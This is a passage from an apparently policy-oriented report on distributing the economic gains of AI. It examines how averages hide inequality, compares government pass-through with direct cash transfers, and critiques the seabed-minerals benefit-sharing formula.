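A third reason is that the country someone lives in still strongly predicts their income. Milanovic compares the rich "core" of Western Europe, North America, Oceania and Japan with the rest of the world excluding China. In 2018, after adjusting for price differences, the median income in the core was 8.2 times the median elsewhere. Only 1.4 per cent of people in the core had incomes below the other group's median, and 2.9 per cent of the other group had incomes above the core's median. If you knew only that one person lived in Denmark and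 another in Tanzania, you could almost always guess correctly which was richer.

At market exchange rates, the ratio of the medians was 22.6. Price-adjusted figures are better for comparing what people can afford in general, because rent and haircuts are cheaper in poor countries. But companies usually price AI chips in dollars, and often AI subscriptions, so the larger gap at market rates is closer to the difference in how much of these people can afford.

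The best argument for averages is that in very poor countries, a low average limits what even the fairest government can do. The World Inequality Database's *World Inequality Report 2026* puts average income at about €50 a month in Burundi and €12,110 in Luxembourg. If Burundi's government shared out the country's income perfectly equally, each person would still have only €50. A low average also limits public services. The same report puts yearly education spending at €220 per child in sub-Saharan Africa and €9,020 in North America and Oceania. The average alone is therefore enough to show that a forecast of AI leaving Burundi's average income unchanged would be very bad news for nearly everyone who lives there.

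If a country's average is low, most of its people must be poor, but a high or rising average doesn't guarantee that most of them are doing well.

### How unequal the world is now

According to the *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth of the world's people receive 53 per cent of its income and the poorest half receive 8 per cent. Wealth is even more unequal, with the richest tenth owning 75 per cent and the poorest half owning 2 per cent. The average person in North America and Oceania has about thirteen times the income of the average person in sub-Saharan Africa. Gaps within regions are also large. The top tenth receive 36 per cent of income in Europe, the least unequal region, and 57 per cent in Latin America.

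Milanovic uses the mean log deviation to estimate how much of this inequality lies between countries. This measure is closely related to the Theil index, but it weights countries by population rather than by income.

| Milanovic's estimates | 1988 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Between countries | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Within countries | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Between countries, as a share of the total | 81% | 55% |

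These totals can also be converted into Atkinson's terms. When *ε* is 1, the equally distributed equivalent income is the average multiplied by e to the power of minus the mean log deviation. It was about 37 per cent of average world income in 1988 and 49 per cent in 2018. Average income rose by about 70 per cent over those thirty years, so by this standard the world became much better off, and by more than the average shows.

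Other studies find that less of the inequality lies between countries. The World Inequality Report's *Global inequality from 1820 to now* (2021), from the same research group as the 2026 report, puts the between-country part of the Theil index at around 10 per cent in 1820, more than 55 per cent in 1980 and around 30 per cent in 2020. Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman (2026) measure inequality in spending in *The present and future of global inequality*. They put the between-country part at about 70 per cent in 2000 and expect inequality within countries to make up more than half of the total by the mid-2030s.

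Much of the disagreement probably concerns the rich. Household surveys tend to miss very high incomes, and the World Inequality Report includes estimates of them, which raises measured inequality within countries. Spending is also more equal than income because rich people save more. In 2025, the top tenth of the world's people spent 18 times as much on average as the bottom half, according to Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues. For income, the World Inequality Report's *Global Economic Inequality* puts the ratio at 31.

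The difference matters for AI because a large part of the gains may go to people whom surveys miss. Perfect country averages would capture a little over half of world inequality on Milanovic's figures, but less than a third on the other estimate. All three groups of researchers agree that the between-country share has fallen substantially since the 1980s, so averages already capture less of world inequality than they used to.

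For decades, China's growth reduced world inequality almost regardless of who in China received the money, because nearly everyone there was poor by world standards. Milanovic calculates that, at today's level of inequality, an income gain reduces the world's Gini coefficient (another common measure of inequality) only if it goes to someone below about the 81st percentile of world income. In 2018, a quarter of city dwellers in China and 4 per cent of people in the countryside were already above that point. If AI adds a trillion dollars to China's economy, the country's average income will rise by the same amount whoever receives the money, but the world could become more equal if it goes to farm workers in Gansu, or less equal if it goes to software executives in Shenzhen.

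### What the projections for AI cover

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), is one of the most detailed projections of how AI will affect different countries. It starts with three features of each economy. *Exposure* is how much of the work people do there overlaps with what AI can do. Up to 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed, compared with 42 per cent in emerging markets and 26 per cent in low-income countries. *Preparedness* covers institutions, digital infrastructure and skills, and *access* covers the chips, data centres and data that AI needs. The researchers use these features to estimate how much AI will raise productivity in each place, then enter the results into the IMF's model of the world economy.

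In a high-growth scenario, AI raises world GDP by nearly 4 per cent over ten years and US GDP by 5.6 per cent. In a low-growth scenario, the gains are 1.3 and 1.9 per cent. Advanced economies gain up to twice as much as low-income countries. If poorer countries have limited access to the technology, the effect on growth is more than three times as large in the United States as in low-income countries. Better preparation only partly closes these gaps.

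Cerutti and colleagues say they don't address wage inequality or the concentration of wealth within countries, and their model doesn't explicitly include unemployment. Their projection therefore covers only national totals, from which one can calculate averages. It also describes a fairly ordinary technology, nothing like an industrial revolution, since an extra 4 per cent over a decade is about 0.4 per cent a year.

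In these scenarios, poor countries gain, but less than rich ones, so inequality between countries rises. In the fifty-person world, the gap between the countries narrowed even though most people lost. Together, the two cases suggest that a change in inequality between countries is weak evidence about whether poor people are better off.

*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, also compares economies and reaches a similar conclusion about the short run. Industries that rely on knowledge and skilled labour gain most from AI, and advanced economies have more of them.

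*The Next Great Divergence*, a December 2025 report by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), also warns that unequal readiness for AI could drive countries apart, much as the Industrial Revolution did in the nineteenth century. Two in three people already use AI tools in some high-income economies, compared with about 5 per cent in many low-income countries. The report mainly assesses how well prepared countries are in areas such as skills, connectivity, computing power and regulation. It also estimates that AI could add about 2 percentage points to annual GDP growth once it is in wide use, and close to $1 trillion to the GDP of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) over a decade.

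Two extra points a year would add up to about 22 per cent over ten years, more than five times the IMF's high scenario, so experts disagree widely even on the averages. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a set of slides by UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, opens with a warning about such forecasts, using the example of Thomas Edison, who was sure that motion pictures would make books obsolete and that schools would teach everything by film.

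UNDP's main claim is about countries, but it pays more attention to people than the IMF does. Women in South Asia are up to 40 per cent less likely than men to own a smartphone, and AI could affect women's jobs at nearly twice the rate of men's. These facts suggest who might miss out, but UNDP's summary of the report doesn't project anyone's income. If $1 trillion over ten years were divided evenly among the roughly 680 million people in ASEAN, each would get about $150 a year, but that average doesn't show what a street vendor in Manila will get.

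An earlier paper, *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024), modelled the effects on three groups of workers in each of seventeen regions: the highest-earning 4 per cent, the next 20 per cent and the remaining 76 per cent. In its main scenario, labour's share of American income falls ten times as fast as it otherwise would, and the share going to owners of capital rises from about 34 per cent to 60 per cent by 2060.

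In the model, the new technology makes American GDP more than 70 per cent higher by 2050 than it would have been, but leaves world GDP virtually unchanged. Businesses adopt the technology first where labour is expensive and capital is cheap, as in the United States. Their demand for investment pushes up interest rates everywhere. Investors then move their money out of countries that haven't adopted the technology, and growth there slows. China doesn't adopt it until 2046 in the model. That date is already hard to reconcile with China being home to the strongest makers of open AI models, although a country can build such models without automating its whole economy with them.

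Within the United States, the results depend heavily on whether the new technology favours highly skilled workers. In the main scenario, which leaves out this effect, everyone gains, but very unequally. By 2060, average pay in the bottom group is $10,000 a year higher than in 2022, and in the top group it is $350,000 higher. When Benzell and Ye include the effect, the boost to American GDP is about half as large but still substantial. Yet everyone in the bottom 76 per cent born before 2060 is worse off than without the technology, and so is everyone in the middle group born before 2035.

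As in the fifty-person world, average income rises and most people lose, this time in a model with more than 450 parameters. This is one scenario, and Benzell and Ye don't say how likely it is. A reader who saw only the GDP figures could not tell it apart from a milder version of the first scenario, in which everybody gains. Even this study reports results by skill group only for the United States. For Africa, India and China, where most of the world's poor people live, it gives growth rates instead.

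### When labour's share of income falls

Averages have been a fair guide to most people's incomes partly because most people live on wages, and wages have made up most of national income. Labour income per person equals average income multiplied by labour's share of national income. It rises and falls with average income as long as that share stays the same, but if the share drops, labour income per person falls unless average income grows enough to make up for it.

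When labour's share of income falls, average income has to grow by a factor of at least the old share divided by the new one to keep labour income per person from falling. In Benzell and Ye's main scenario, labour's share goes from about 66 per cent to 40 per cent. Dividing 66 by 40 gives 1.65, so average income would have to grow by 65 per cent. If it rose by only 50 per cent, from $40,000 to $60,000, labour income per person would fall from $26,400 to $24,000, and someone with no investments would probably be poorer despite the higher average.

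If average income instead tripled to $120,000, labour income would reach $48,000 a head despite labour's smaller share. A forecast of average income is therefore of limited use to people who live on wages without a forecast of labour's share.

A falling share wouldn't matter much if everyone owned a similar amount of capital. If the ten people in country A owned its AI systems equally, each would have an income of 51 and the average would describe all of them. In reality, ownership is far from equal. *Capitalization of the world* (Milanovic and Ranaldi, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 94 per cent in 2020 for income from interest, dividends, rents and private pensions. The coefficient is 0 per cent when everyone has the same and close to 100 per cent when one person has everything. Only 27 per cent of the world's people received more than $100 a year from these sources. If AI tripled the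 return on capital, someone who had been getting $100 would gain $200, and most people would gain less.

Ownership has been spreading. In 2000, the Gini coefficient was 97 per cent and only 12 per cent of people were above the $100 line. But at the pace since then, it would take nearly another century for everyone to cross it. Ownership of AI companies may be more concentrated than ownership of capital in general. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues say that the half a million people with more than $30 million each dominate ownership of the AI companies now driving growth.

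GDP also includes the profits that businesses in a country earn for foreign owners, so even the national total can overstate what residents receive. If an American company built a data centre in Kenya that earned $1 billion a year in profit, Kenya's GDP would include that profit, but its people might receive only the local wages and taxes. Ireland's GDP is far above its residents' income for this reason. National income, which the World Inequality Report uses, leaves out profits that belong to foreigners, so it gives a better average for countries that host AI infrastructure without owning it.

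Government can weaken the link between ownership and living standards. The *World Inequality Report 2026* finds that taxes and transfers together reduce income gaps by more than 40 per cent in Europe but have little effect in sub-Saharan Africa. Most of the reduction comes from transfers such as pensions and social benefits. When average income rises, a person who owns nothing is therefore more likely to share in the gain in Belgium than in Chad. Average income is often the least reliable guide to whether people will receive the gains in the countries where they need them most.

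Country averages can also make ordinary people look worse off than they are, because GDP misses much of the benefit of free digital services. Cheaper goods could have a similar effect. This is another reason to look directly at how people are doing.

### The data that would settle the matter

Researchers could settle whether averages are still a good guide by comparing average income every year with median income and the income of the poorest half. If these grow about as fast as the average in countries that use AI heavily, critics of averages have little reason to worry. If the average grows faster, forecasts like the IMF's will become less and less useful for judging how most people are doing.

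No country yet publishes everything this would take. The World Inequality Lab and UNDP score governments from 0 to 20 on how openly they report inequality. A score of 20 requires yearly figures on both income and wealth that combine household surveys with tax records, and no country has reached it. Both sources are needed because the rich often don't answer surveys, while many of the poor are missing from tax records because they earn too little to file a return or work in jobs not reported to the tax office. Surveys also measure different things in different places. Our World in Data's *Economic Inequality* notes that the World Bank's figures use income in high-income countries and consumption in most others.

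The largest gap is in data on ownership. IIASA's *Subnational income inequality* quotes the researcher Daniel Chrisendo as saying that information on wealth is much less complete than information on income. To find out who gains from an AI company, researchers would have to trace its shares through pension funds, holding companies and tax havens to the people who own them, and record where they live and how rich they are. Nobody can yet say with much confidence what fraction of AI profits goes to the poorest half of Indians, for example, though it is presumably close to zero.

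To learn whether AI has harmed particular people, researchers would also need to track those people's incomes over time. The Theil index and Atkinson's measure depend only on how many people have each income, not on who those people are. If a translator and a plumber swapped incomes, neither measure would change, even if the translator had lost her career.

Finally, even figures for "individuals" are usually averages. Surveys divide a household's total income by its number of members, which assumes that they share it equally. The *World Inequality Report 2026* finds that women receive just over a quarter of the world's labour income, and only 16 per cent in the Middle East and North Africa. If a woman's husband keeps his wages for himself, most surveys still record her as having half of what the couple earns. Household averages can therefore hide inequality as country averages do, and surveys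 would have to ask what each member can actually spend to reveal it.

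## Whether benefits given to governments reach people

A rich country that wants to help poor people in Malawi can pay Malawi's government, or it can try to pay the people themselves. For an ethical individualist, the choice depends largely on which helps people more, and economists have collected much evidence on this.

### Pass-through and the break-even value

Pass-through is the share of a benefit given to a government or other intermediary that reaches the intended people. Suppose a fund sends 100 units to a government whose pass-through is 60 per cent. People get services that cost 60 units to provide. If the fund instead pays people directly and spends 10 units on finding and paying them, they get 90 units in cash. The government is the better recipient only if each unit spent on services is worth more than 1.5 units of cash to the people who use them.

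Giving money to a government benefits people more than giving them cash directly if a unit of services is worth more to them than (1 − *c*)/*p* units of cash, where *p* is the pass-through (the share of the government's money that reaches people as services) and *c* is the share of the cash program's money spent on delivery.

A delivery cost of 10 per cent is slightly optimistic. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people by mobile phone, says that 83 per cent of each donated dollar reaches recipients, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *700 dolar nakit verip deney yaptılar, ülke bir anda değişti*. *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026) reports that the charity's current programme in Malawi has a budget of $198 million to pay up to 230,000 adults about $700 each. Those payments would total up to about $161 million, or 81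 per cent of the budget, which is close to GiveDirectly's figure.

| Government's pass-through | Value services need if cash costs 10% to deliver | Value services need if cash costs 17% to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.92 | 6.38 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| 80% | 1.13 | 1.04 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The economists Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson surveyed Ugandan primary schools and found that in the early 1990s the schools received on average only 13 per cent of the grants that the central government had set aside for them. By 2001, they were receiving more than 80 per cent. In the meantime the government had begun publishing the payments in newspapers, but it had also made other reforms, so it's hard to say how much publication contributed. Still, the share of a government's money that reaches the intended recipients can clearly change a lot within a decade.

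Auditors can overestimate pass-through. Suppose a donor pays for 100 nurses, and the health ministry responds by moving the money it would have spent on those nurses to the army. The auditors will find 100 nurses, but the country has no more nurses than it would have had anyway. Economists call money that can be shifted like this fungible. To measure pass-through properly, researchers have to compare what happened to patients with what would have happened without the grant.

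### Aid payments and offshore accounts

A common worry about aid is that rulers steal it. Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022), in *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, looked for signs of this in the 22 countries that depended most on World Bank aid between 1990 and 2010. They compared the aid paid out each quarter with changes in the deposits that the countries' residents held abroad. When a country received aid worth 1 per cent of its GDP, deposits in havens such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands rose by 3.4 per cent in the same quarter. Deposits in countries with less bank secrecy, such as Germany and France, did not rise. Haven deposits averaged 2.2 per cent of GDP, so the increase was worth about 0.075 per cent of GDP, or 7.5 per cent of the aid.

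The timing makes this fairly convincing. If crises had caused both the aid and the flight of money, deposits would probably have started rising before the aid arrived, and they didn't. The result also held when Andersen and colleagues left out wars, natural disasters and financial crises. They can't see who owns the accounts, so some of the money might be honest earnings that local contractors moved abroad. But in that case the flows should have been larger where local contractors did more of the work, and they were smaller.

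The estimate probably understates theft, because it leaves out money spent on houses and cars and money held through shell companies. It also doesn't measure waste, so it doesn't show that 92.5 per cent of the aid reached the people it was supposed to help.

Leakage rose with dependence on aid. It was around 4 per cent across a wider group of 46 countries, a figure statistically indistinguishable from zero, and around 15 per cent in the seven most dependent countries. A large fund for sharing AI gains could be much larger than existing aid. In a country as poor as Burundi, a payment of $100 a year for each person would be roughly a seventh of national income, whereas World Bank aid averaged less than 3 per cent of GDP even in the 22 countries. The pattern may partly reflect badly governed countries receiving more aid, so a bigger fund wouldn't necessarily leak more, but the low figures for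 ordinary aid may not apply to it.

The World Bank also monitors its projects, which probably deters some theft. Andersen and colleagues cite earlier work estimating that 15 per cent of oil revenue leaked into havens in countries with weak political institutions. Payments from an AI fund might resemble aid or oil revenue, depending on whether anyone checks how governments spend them.

### Oil money and the people who live above it

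Brazil gives coastal municipalities a share of offshore oil revenue based largely on geography, which makes it a good place to study windfalls. *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2009) found that oil-rich municipalities took in more money and reported spending more on services, but living standards rose by less than the spending would suggest, if at all. A later version compares 31 coastal areas that had offshore oil with 156 that had none. Reported spending rose on housing, education, health, transport and payments to households, but household incomes barely improved. People also didn't move to the oil-rich areas, as they might have if life there had become noticeably better. Caselli and Michaels call the shortfall "missing money" and suspect embezzlement. They searched media and federal police reports and found that very large oil output increased the number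 of alleged crimes linked to mayors.

Some of the money seems to help mayors stay in office. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) studies about 950 municipalities and finds that oil royalties raised incumbents' re-election rates where local institutions were weak. Those incumbents expanded public employment and spent more on administration and on their campaigns. This isn't all waste, since a public job benefits whoever gets it. But a mayor who is buying support will give jobs to people with useful connections rather than to the poorest families.

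Governments also seem to spend money better when it comes from their own citizens. Luis Martinez found in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* that extra local tax revenue in Colombian municipalities did more for education, health and water than the same amount of extra oil royalties, even though the rules earmarked royalties for those services. Perhaps people watch money more closely when they have paid it in themselves. If so, money from an international AI fund would be more like royalties than taxes.

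Pogge objects that the right to sell a country's resources rewards people for seizing power. A fund that paid AI money to every recognised government would increase that reward. If it paid $100 per person each year, control of a country of 20 million people would be worth another $2 billion a year. The fund could refuse to pay governments that took power by force, but the people living under them would then lose the money too, unless the fund had some other way to reach them.

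### Dividends in Alaska and North Carolina

Alaska has paid its residents a share of its oil wealth since 1982, from an investment fund that Fortune (2025) valued at $83 billion. The dividend was more than $3,000 in 2022. In 2025, more than 600,000 people were due to receive $1,000 each (Alaska Department of Revenue, *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount*, 2025). The 2026 dividend is $1,200, including $200 towards energy costs (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026).

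The oil money behind Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend reaches the state first, and the legislature decides how much to pass on, though people often cite the dividend as an example of giving wealth to individuals instead of the state. Since 2018, lawmakers have also used the fund's earnings to pay for government, as Fortune (2022) reported. The fund now covers 50 to 60 per cent of state operations in an ordinary year, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Paying $1,000 to everyone was expected to cost $685 million, more than any state department except education and health. Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in others. Alaskans do get the money, but the amount depends on the same politics as any other public spending.

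The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states and found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. This is evidence against the worry that such payments will make people stop working.

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, pays its members from casino revenue. Yelizarova's essay *The Missing Institution*, which proposes a global dividend, puts the payments at $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year. Tribal law entitles members to these payments, whereas Alaska can reduce or pause its dividend in a budget crisis. The tribe holds children's shares in trust until they grow up.

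Researchers were already interviewing Cherokee and non-Cherokee children in the area when the payments began in the 1990s, so they could compare families that got the money with neighbours who didn't, and younger children with those who had nearly left home. In a 2010 paper, Randall Akee and colleagues found that about $4,000 extra a year led to roughly one more year of schooling by the age of 21 in the poorest households. It also made 16- and 17-year-olds 22 per cent less likely to commit a minor crime. Other studies of the same payments found lower rates of substance use disorders, according to GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026). These are large effects, but they come from one small community in a rich country where schools were already available.

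### Cash trials in Kenya

Some of the most informative experiments with direct payments have taken place in Kenyan villages, where almost everyone can receive money by phone.

In one randomised trial, GiveDirectly gave $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households, about three-quarters of what such a household spends in a year. Researchers chose at random which villages would receive the money. Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) later collected records of more than 100,000 births for *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*. In households with a pregnancy while the payments were arriving, infant deaths fell by 48 per cent, or about 19 fewer deaths per 1,000 births. Women were healthier and worked about half as many hours in the last months of pregnancy and the first months after the birth, and hospital births rose by 45 per cent. The effect on infant deaths disappeared if the last payment came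 before the third trimester, probably because families had already spent the money.

The benefits of cash depended partly on existing hospitals and trained doctors, since hospital births rose mainly among families who lived relatively close to a hospital. But deaths also fell substantially in remote areas, so cash helped even where there was less to spend it on.

A second trial tests a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups:

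- In 44 villages, each adult gets about $0.75 a day for twelve years.
- In 80 villages, each adult got the same amount for two years.
- In 71 villages, each adult got about $500 at once.
- In 100 villages, nobody got anything.

The money goes to each adult rather than to the household, so a woman who leaves her husband can take her payments with her. This partly addresses the problem of husbands who don't share.

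The researchers surveyed people after almost two years, when the three paid groups had received about the same amount. In the twelve-year villages, businesses' revenue minus costs was about 50 per cent higher than in the unpaid villages, and there were 25 per cent more businesses outside farming. People worked about as much as before, but more for themselves and less for wages. They consumed only 5 per cent more. Lump sums helped local businesses about as much as the twelve-year payments did, but two years of small payments helped less, perhaps because families couldn't save enough from them to start a business. Lump sums did less for mental health than either kind of regular payment. The twelve-year payments are due to end in 2030, so it is too early for the most interesting comparison, between people who still have an income and people who had a windfall long ago.

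Cash transfers have generally worked well elsewhere too. A meta-analysis of 115 studies of 72 programmes in low- and middle-income countries found positive average effects on ten of thirteen outcomes, including income, food security, school enrolment and children's height (Knight, 2026, *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*). There is less evidence on whether the gains last. GiveDirectly, reviewing its own programmes, says early, unpublished results from Kenya show recipients spending about 12 per cent more than similar households up to seven years later. It expects ten-year results by mid-2027. It also describes a Ugandan programme whose recipients kept little of their advantage after nine years, although the men among them coped better during the pandemic.

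Cash payments can also benefit the recipients' neighbours. Dennis Egger, an Oxford economist who has studied the Kenyan payments, finds that each dollar produces about $2.50 of local economic activity over 30 months, with only marginal price rises, as Knight reports. This makes cash look better than the 90 units in the example, but nurses and builders on the government payroll spend their wages locally too, so a fair comparison has to count that spending as well. Prices might also rise more if everyone in a country received money at once, because a village can buy more goods from the next town, while a whole country has to import them or produce more.

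### What people can't buy one at a time

A family can use cash to buy food, a roof or a sewing machine, but not a power grid. Suppose a power line to a village of 500 households costs $100,000 and is worth $300 to each household, or $150,000 in total. Giving each household $200 would cover the cost, but no household could build the line alone, and each would do best by keeping its money and letting the others pay. The line will be built only if someone can collect the money or spend it on everyone's behalf.

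The line is worth 1.5 times what it costs, which is the break-even value for a government with 60 per cent pass-through. A donor would have to give that government about $167,000 for $100,000 to reach the project and build a line worth $150,000. The same $167,000, sent directly at a 10 per cent delivery cost, would also put about $150,000 in people's hands. So a government that loses 40 per cent of the money can match direct payments if it builds something valuable enough, and a line worth three times its cost would provide about twice as much value as direct payments.

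Vaccination can be worth far more than parents would pay for it, because a vaccinated child also protects the baby next door. Parents deciding whether to spend $10 on a vaccine may not count that benefit, so too few buy it. Giving families money, in any amount, would not have eradicated smallpox, because health workers had to find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, including people who would never have paid.

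Courts are an even clearer case, because a judge hired by one side is useless to the other. Schooling is a less clear case, because parents can buy it and many poor parents do. But someone still has to train the teachers, set the exams and pay for children whose parents can't or won't buy it.

Researchers have also measured benefits to individuals from money that went through governments. Brazil's federal government gives municipalities more money per person if their populations fall just on the right side of certain thresholds, so researchers can compare similar towns near a threshold. A study by Stephan Litschig, cited by Caselli and Michaels, found that this money led to more spending on education and to gains in schooling. In the version Litschig published with Kevin Morrison in 2013, the transfers raised local spending by about 20 per cent over four years in the 1980s. Average schooling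 rose by about 7 per cent, and the poverty rate fell by about 4 percentage points. The oil windfalls came later and under different rules, so the results aren't fully comparable, but Brazilian municipalities evidently don't always lose the money they receive.

Governments can also deliver cash. American children whose families received public cash payments in the 1930s lived about a year longer, got more schooling and earned more as adults, according to research that GiveDirectly cites. A competent government may be the cheapest way to pay people, so the choice between paying governments and paying people is partly a false one.

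Malawi received about $20 billion of aid over twenty years, and its poverty rate stayed much the same, as Sözcü notes. Critics of aid to governments sometimes cite this case, but the aid came to $1 billion a year, or about $50 for each of the country's 21 million people, which would not have made many of them rich even if all of it had reached them.

Bypassing a government may also weaken it. A well-funded foreign scheme can hire away a ministry's best accountants, and people whose income comes from abroad may expect less of their own politicians. If the money later stops, nobody at the ministry has experience running the clinics. This is a serious drawback, although giving a government money it did not have to raise can weaken it too, as the case of the Brazilian mayors shows. One possible compromise is to pay people and let their government tax some of the money back. If Martinez is right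 about taxes, people would then watch the spending more closely. But taxing villagers who work informally and keep no accounts is expensive, and probably hardest for weak governments.

### Choosing a recipient

Direct payment should usually be the default for things that families can buy for themselves. A government handing out food or roofing iron has to be nearly as efficient as a mobile phone transfer to do as much good, and it also has to guess which families need which. For vaccines, power grids and courts, even a mediocre government should usually get the money, because people can't obtain these things individually and the benefits can be several times the cost.

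The exception is a government so unaccountable that it builds little with the money. Giving a large windfall to a government with weak courts, no independent auditors and a frightened press is the riskiest option in the evidence so far, and transformative AI could produce windfalls much larger than oil royalties. A fund could start such a government on small grants for services that outsiders can check, such as vaccinations, and increase the grants if household surveys show results. A survey count of vaccinated children is better evidence than a ministry's own count of the vaccines it bought.

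In most countries, giving some of the money to governments and some directly to people would probably do more good than either alone, because the first clinic in a district is worth far more than the tenth, and the first $500 matters more to a family than the next. Alaska already uses one fund to support its state budget and pay residents, although its politicians argue every year about how to divide the money.

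### People whose government is hostile to them

Pass-through is an average, so, like average income, it can hide how unevenly benefits are distributed. If a government spends 90 per cent of a grant on good services but excludes a minority that makes up a tenth of the population, its pass-through is high even though the minority gets nothing. Myanmar denies citizenship to most of its Rohingya Muslims, so a payment to every registered citizen would miss them. In Afghanistan, the Taliban keep girls out of secondary school, so a grant for secondary schools would educate only boys.

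These people have the strongest reason to want money that doesn't pass through their government, but they are also the hardest to pay directly. The government can deny licences to phone companies and identity documents to customers, and soldiers can take the cash afterwards. A government can also keep half the money without touching anyone's account, by making people change dollars at an official rate that is half the market rate. A list of a persecuted group's names and phone numbers would also be dangerous if the police got hold of it.

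Refugees are easier to reach, provided the host country cooperates. To reach people still inside the country, a fund might work through local charities or informal money brokers and accept higher losses. Even losing half the money may be acceptable if the rest reaches people who would otherwise get nothing. When no safe way exists, the fund could hold people's shares in trust until they can collect them, much as the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians does for its children. That would preserve their claims and keep the money from their rulers, but it wouldn't help people who need it now, such as a sick child.

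Sometimes the only way to reach a child is to deal with a hostile government. Measles vaccine is hard to turn into weapons, and even a brutal regime may let health workers deliver it, perhaps in return for fees or a share of the supplies. An individualist would have to weigh the benefit to children against the harm the regime could do with its share, which it may use against the same children's parents. A fund providing the vaccine would have to estimate how many people that would harm before deciding whether to pay.

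## How existing agreements between states share benefits

Governments would probably need to write a treaty to create a worldwide fund for sharing the gains from AI. They have already agreed on ways to share seabed minerals and vaccines, and have argued for decades about how to divide cuts in carbon emissions. An ethical individualist would judge these arrangements by whether they serve each person.

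### A five-part test

An agreement between states satisfies ethical individualism to the extent that it meets the five conditions below, which are original to this report.

1. *Its formula counts persons.* Two people in the same circumstances should add the same amount to what their countries receive. If everyone matters equally, a person's need can't weigh less because she has more compatriots.
2. *The benefits pass through to people.* The people are the reason for paying, so money that stops at a ministry hasn't yet done its job. Since pass-through varies so much between governments, the agreement has to ask for evidence.
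3. *It covers people without a willing or recognised state.* A person's claim doesn't come from her government, so she can't lose it because her government persecutes her, refuses to sign, or lacks recognition abroad.
4. *It leaves nobody below a stated minimum.* A good total or average doesn't compensate the person who got nothing.
5. *Individuals can find out what the fund paid and can complain.* If the claim belongs to the person, she needs some way to press it. Otherwise she has to rely on her government to report its own failures.

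The fourth condition is the most open to dispute. A strict utilitarian would drop it if reaching the last few people used up resources that could do more good elsewhere. But a benefit usually does most for those who have least, so utilitarians would seldom want to leave the poorest with nothing while the fund still had money. The minimum also has to suit the benefit. A small fund might be able to promise everyone a vaccine, but not a decent income.

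### Seabed minerals and the "benefit of mankind"

Lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on parts of the ocean floor that belong to no country. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea made these minerals "the common heritage of mankind" and provided for the International Seabed Authority to manage them. Under Article 140, mining must benefit "mankind as a whole", with particular consideration for developing states and for peoples who don't yet govern themselves, and the Authority must share the proceeds equitably.

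"Mankind as a whole" sounds like everybody. But in the International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022), a policy brief, the beneficiaries are the Authority's member states, which "collectively represent humanity". The brief compares three formulas for dividing the money among them. The one that came out best gives each country the share

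*S* = √(*P* × *G*/*g*) ÷ Σ √(*P* × *G*/*g*)

where *P* is the country's share of the population of all member states, *g* is its national income per person, *G* is the average of that figure across members, and Σ means adding up over all of them. A larger population raises a country's share, and a higher income lowers it. *G* is the same for every country, so it cancels out and only √(*P*/*g*) matters. The published shares imply that this quantity adds up to about 1.43 for the 167 countries in the calculation.

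| | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members' population (*P*) | 20.51% | 21.23% |
| National income per person (*g*) | $1,916 | $9,320 |
| √(*P*/*g*) | 0.1035 | 0.0477 |
| Share of the money (divide by 1.43) | 7.2% | 3.3% |
| Payment from $250 million | $18.1 million | $8.3 million |

India gets more than twice as much as China because its people are poorer, which looks fair. But the two countries together have over 40 per cent of the population and get less than 11 per cent of the money, because a country's share grows with the square root of its population. If one country has a hundred times as many people as another with the same average income, its share is only ten times as large.

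Dividing a country's share by its population gives a payment per person proportional to 1/√(*P* × *g*), and *P* × *g* is proportional to total national income. People therefore get less the larger their country's economy is, whether because they are richer or because there are more of them. Palau, with about 18,000 people, would get about $22,000 from a pool of $250 million, or $1.20 a person, while India would get 1.3 cents a person. The formula is meant to favour the poor, but it would give Palauans about ninety times as much per person as Indians, even though Palau's average income is nine times India's.

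One of the other formulas leaves out the square root and makes each share proportional to *P*/*g*. An Indian then counts for nine times as much as a Palauan, because the average income in Palau is nine times that in India. The formula still uses national averages, so a Mumbai banker counts for as much as a farm labourer in Bihar, but it satisfies the first condition at the level of detail the data allow.

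The Authority preferred the square-root version partly because it divided the money most equally among member states. A measure that takes states as its unit will favour a formula that limits what the biggest ones get. According to the brief, making the formula favour low incomes more strongly would cause more countries to lose than gain, but this comparison also counts each country as one unit.

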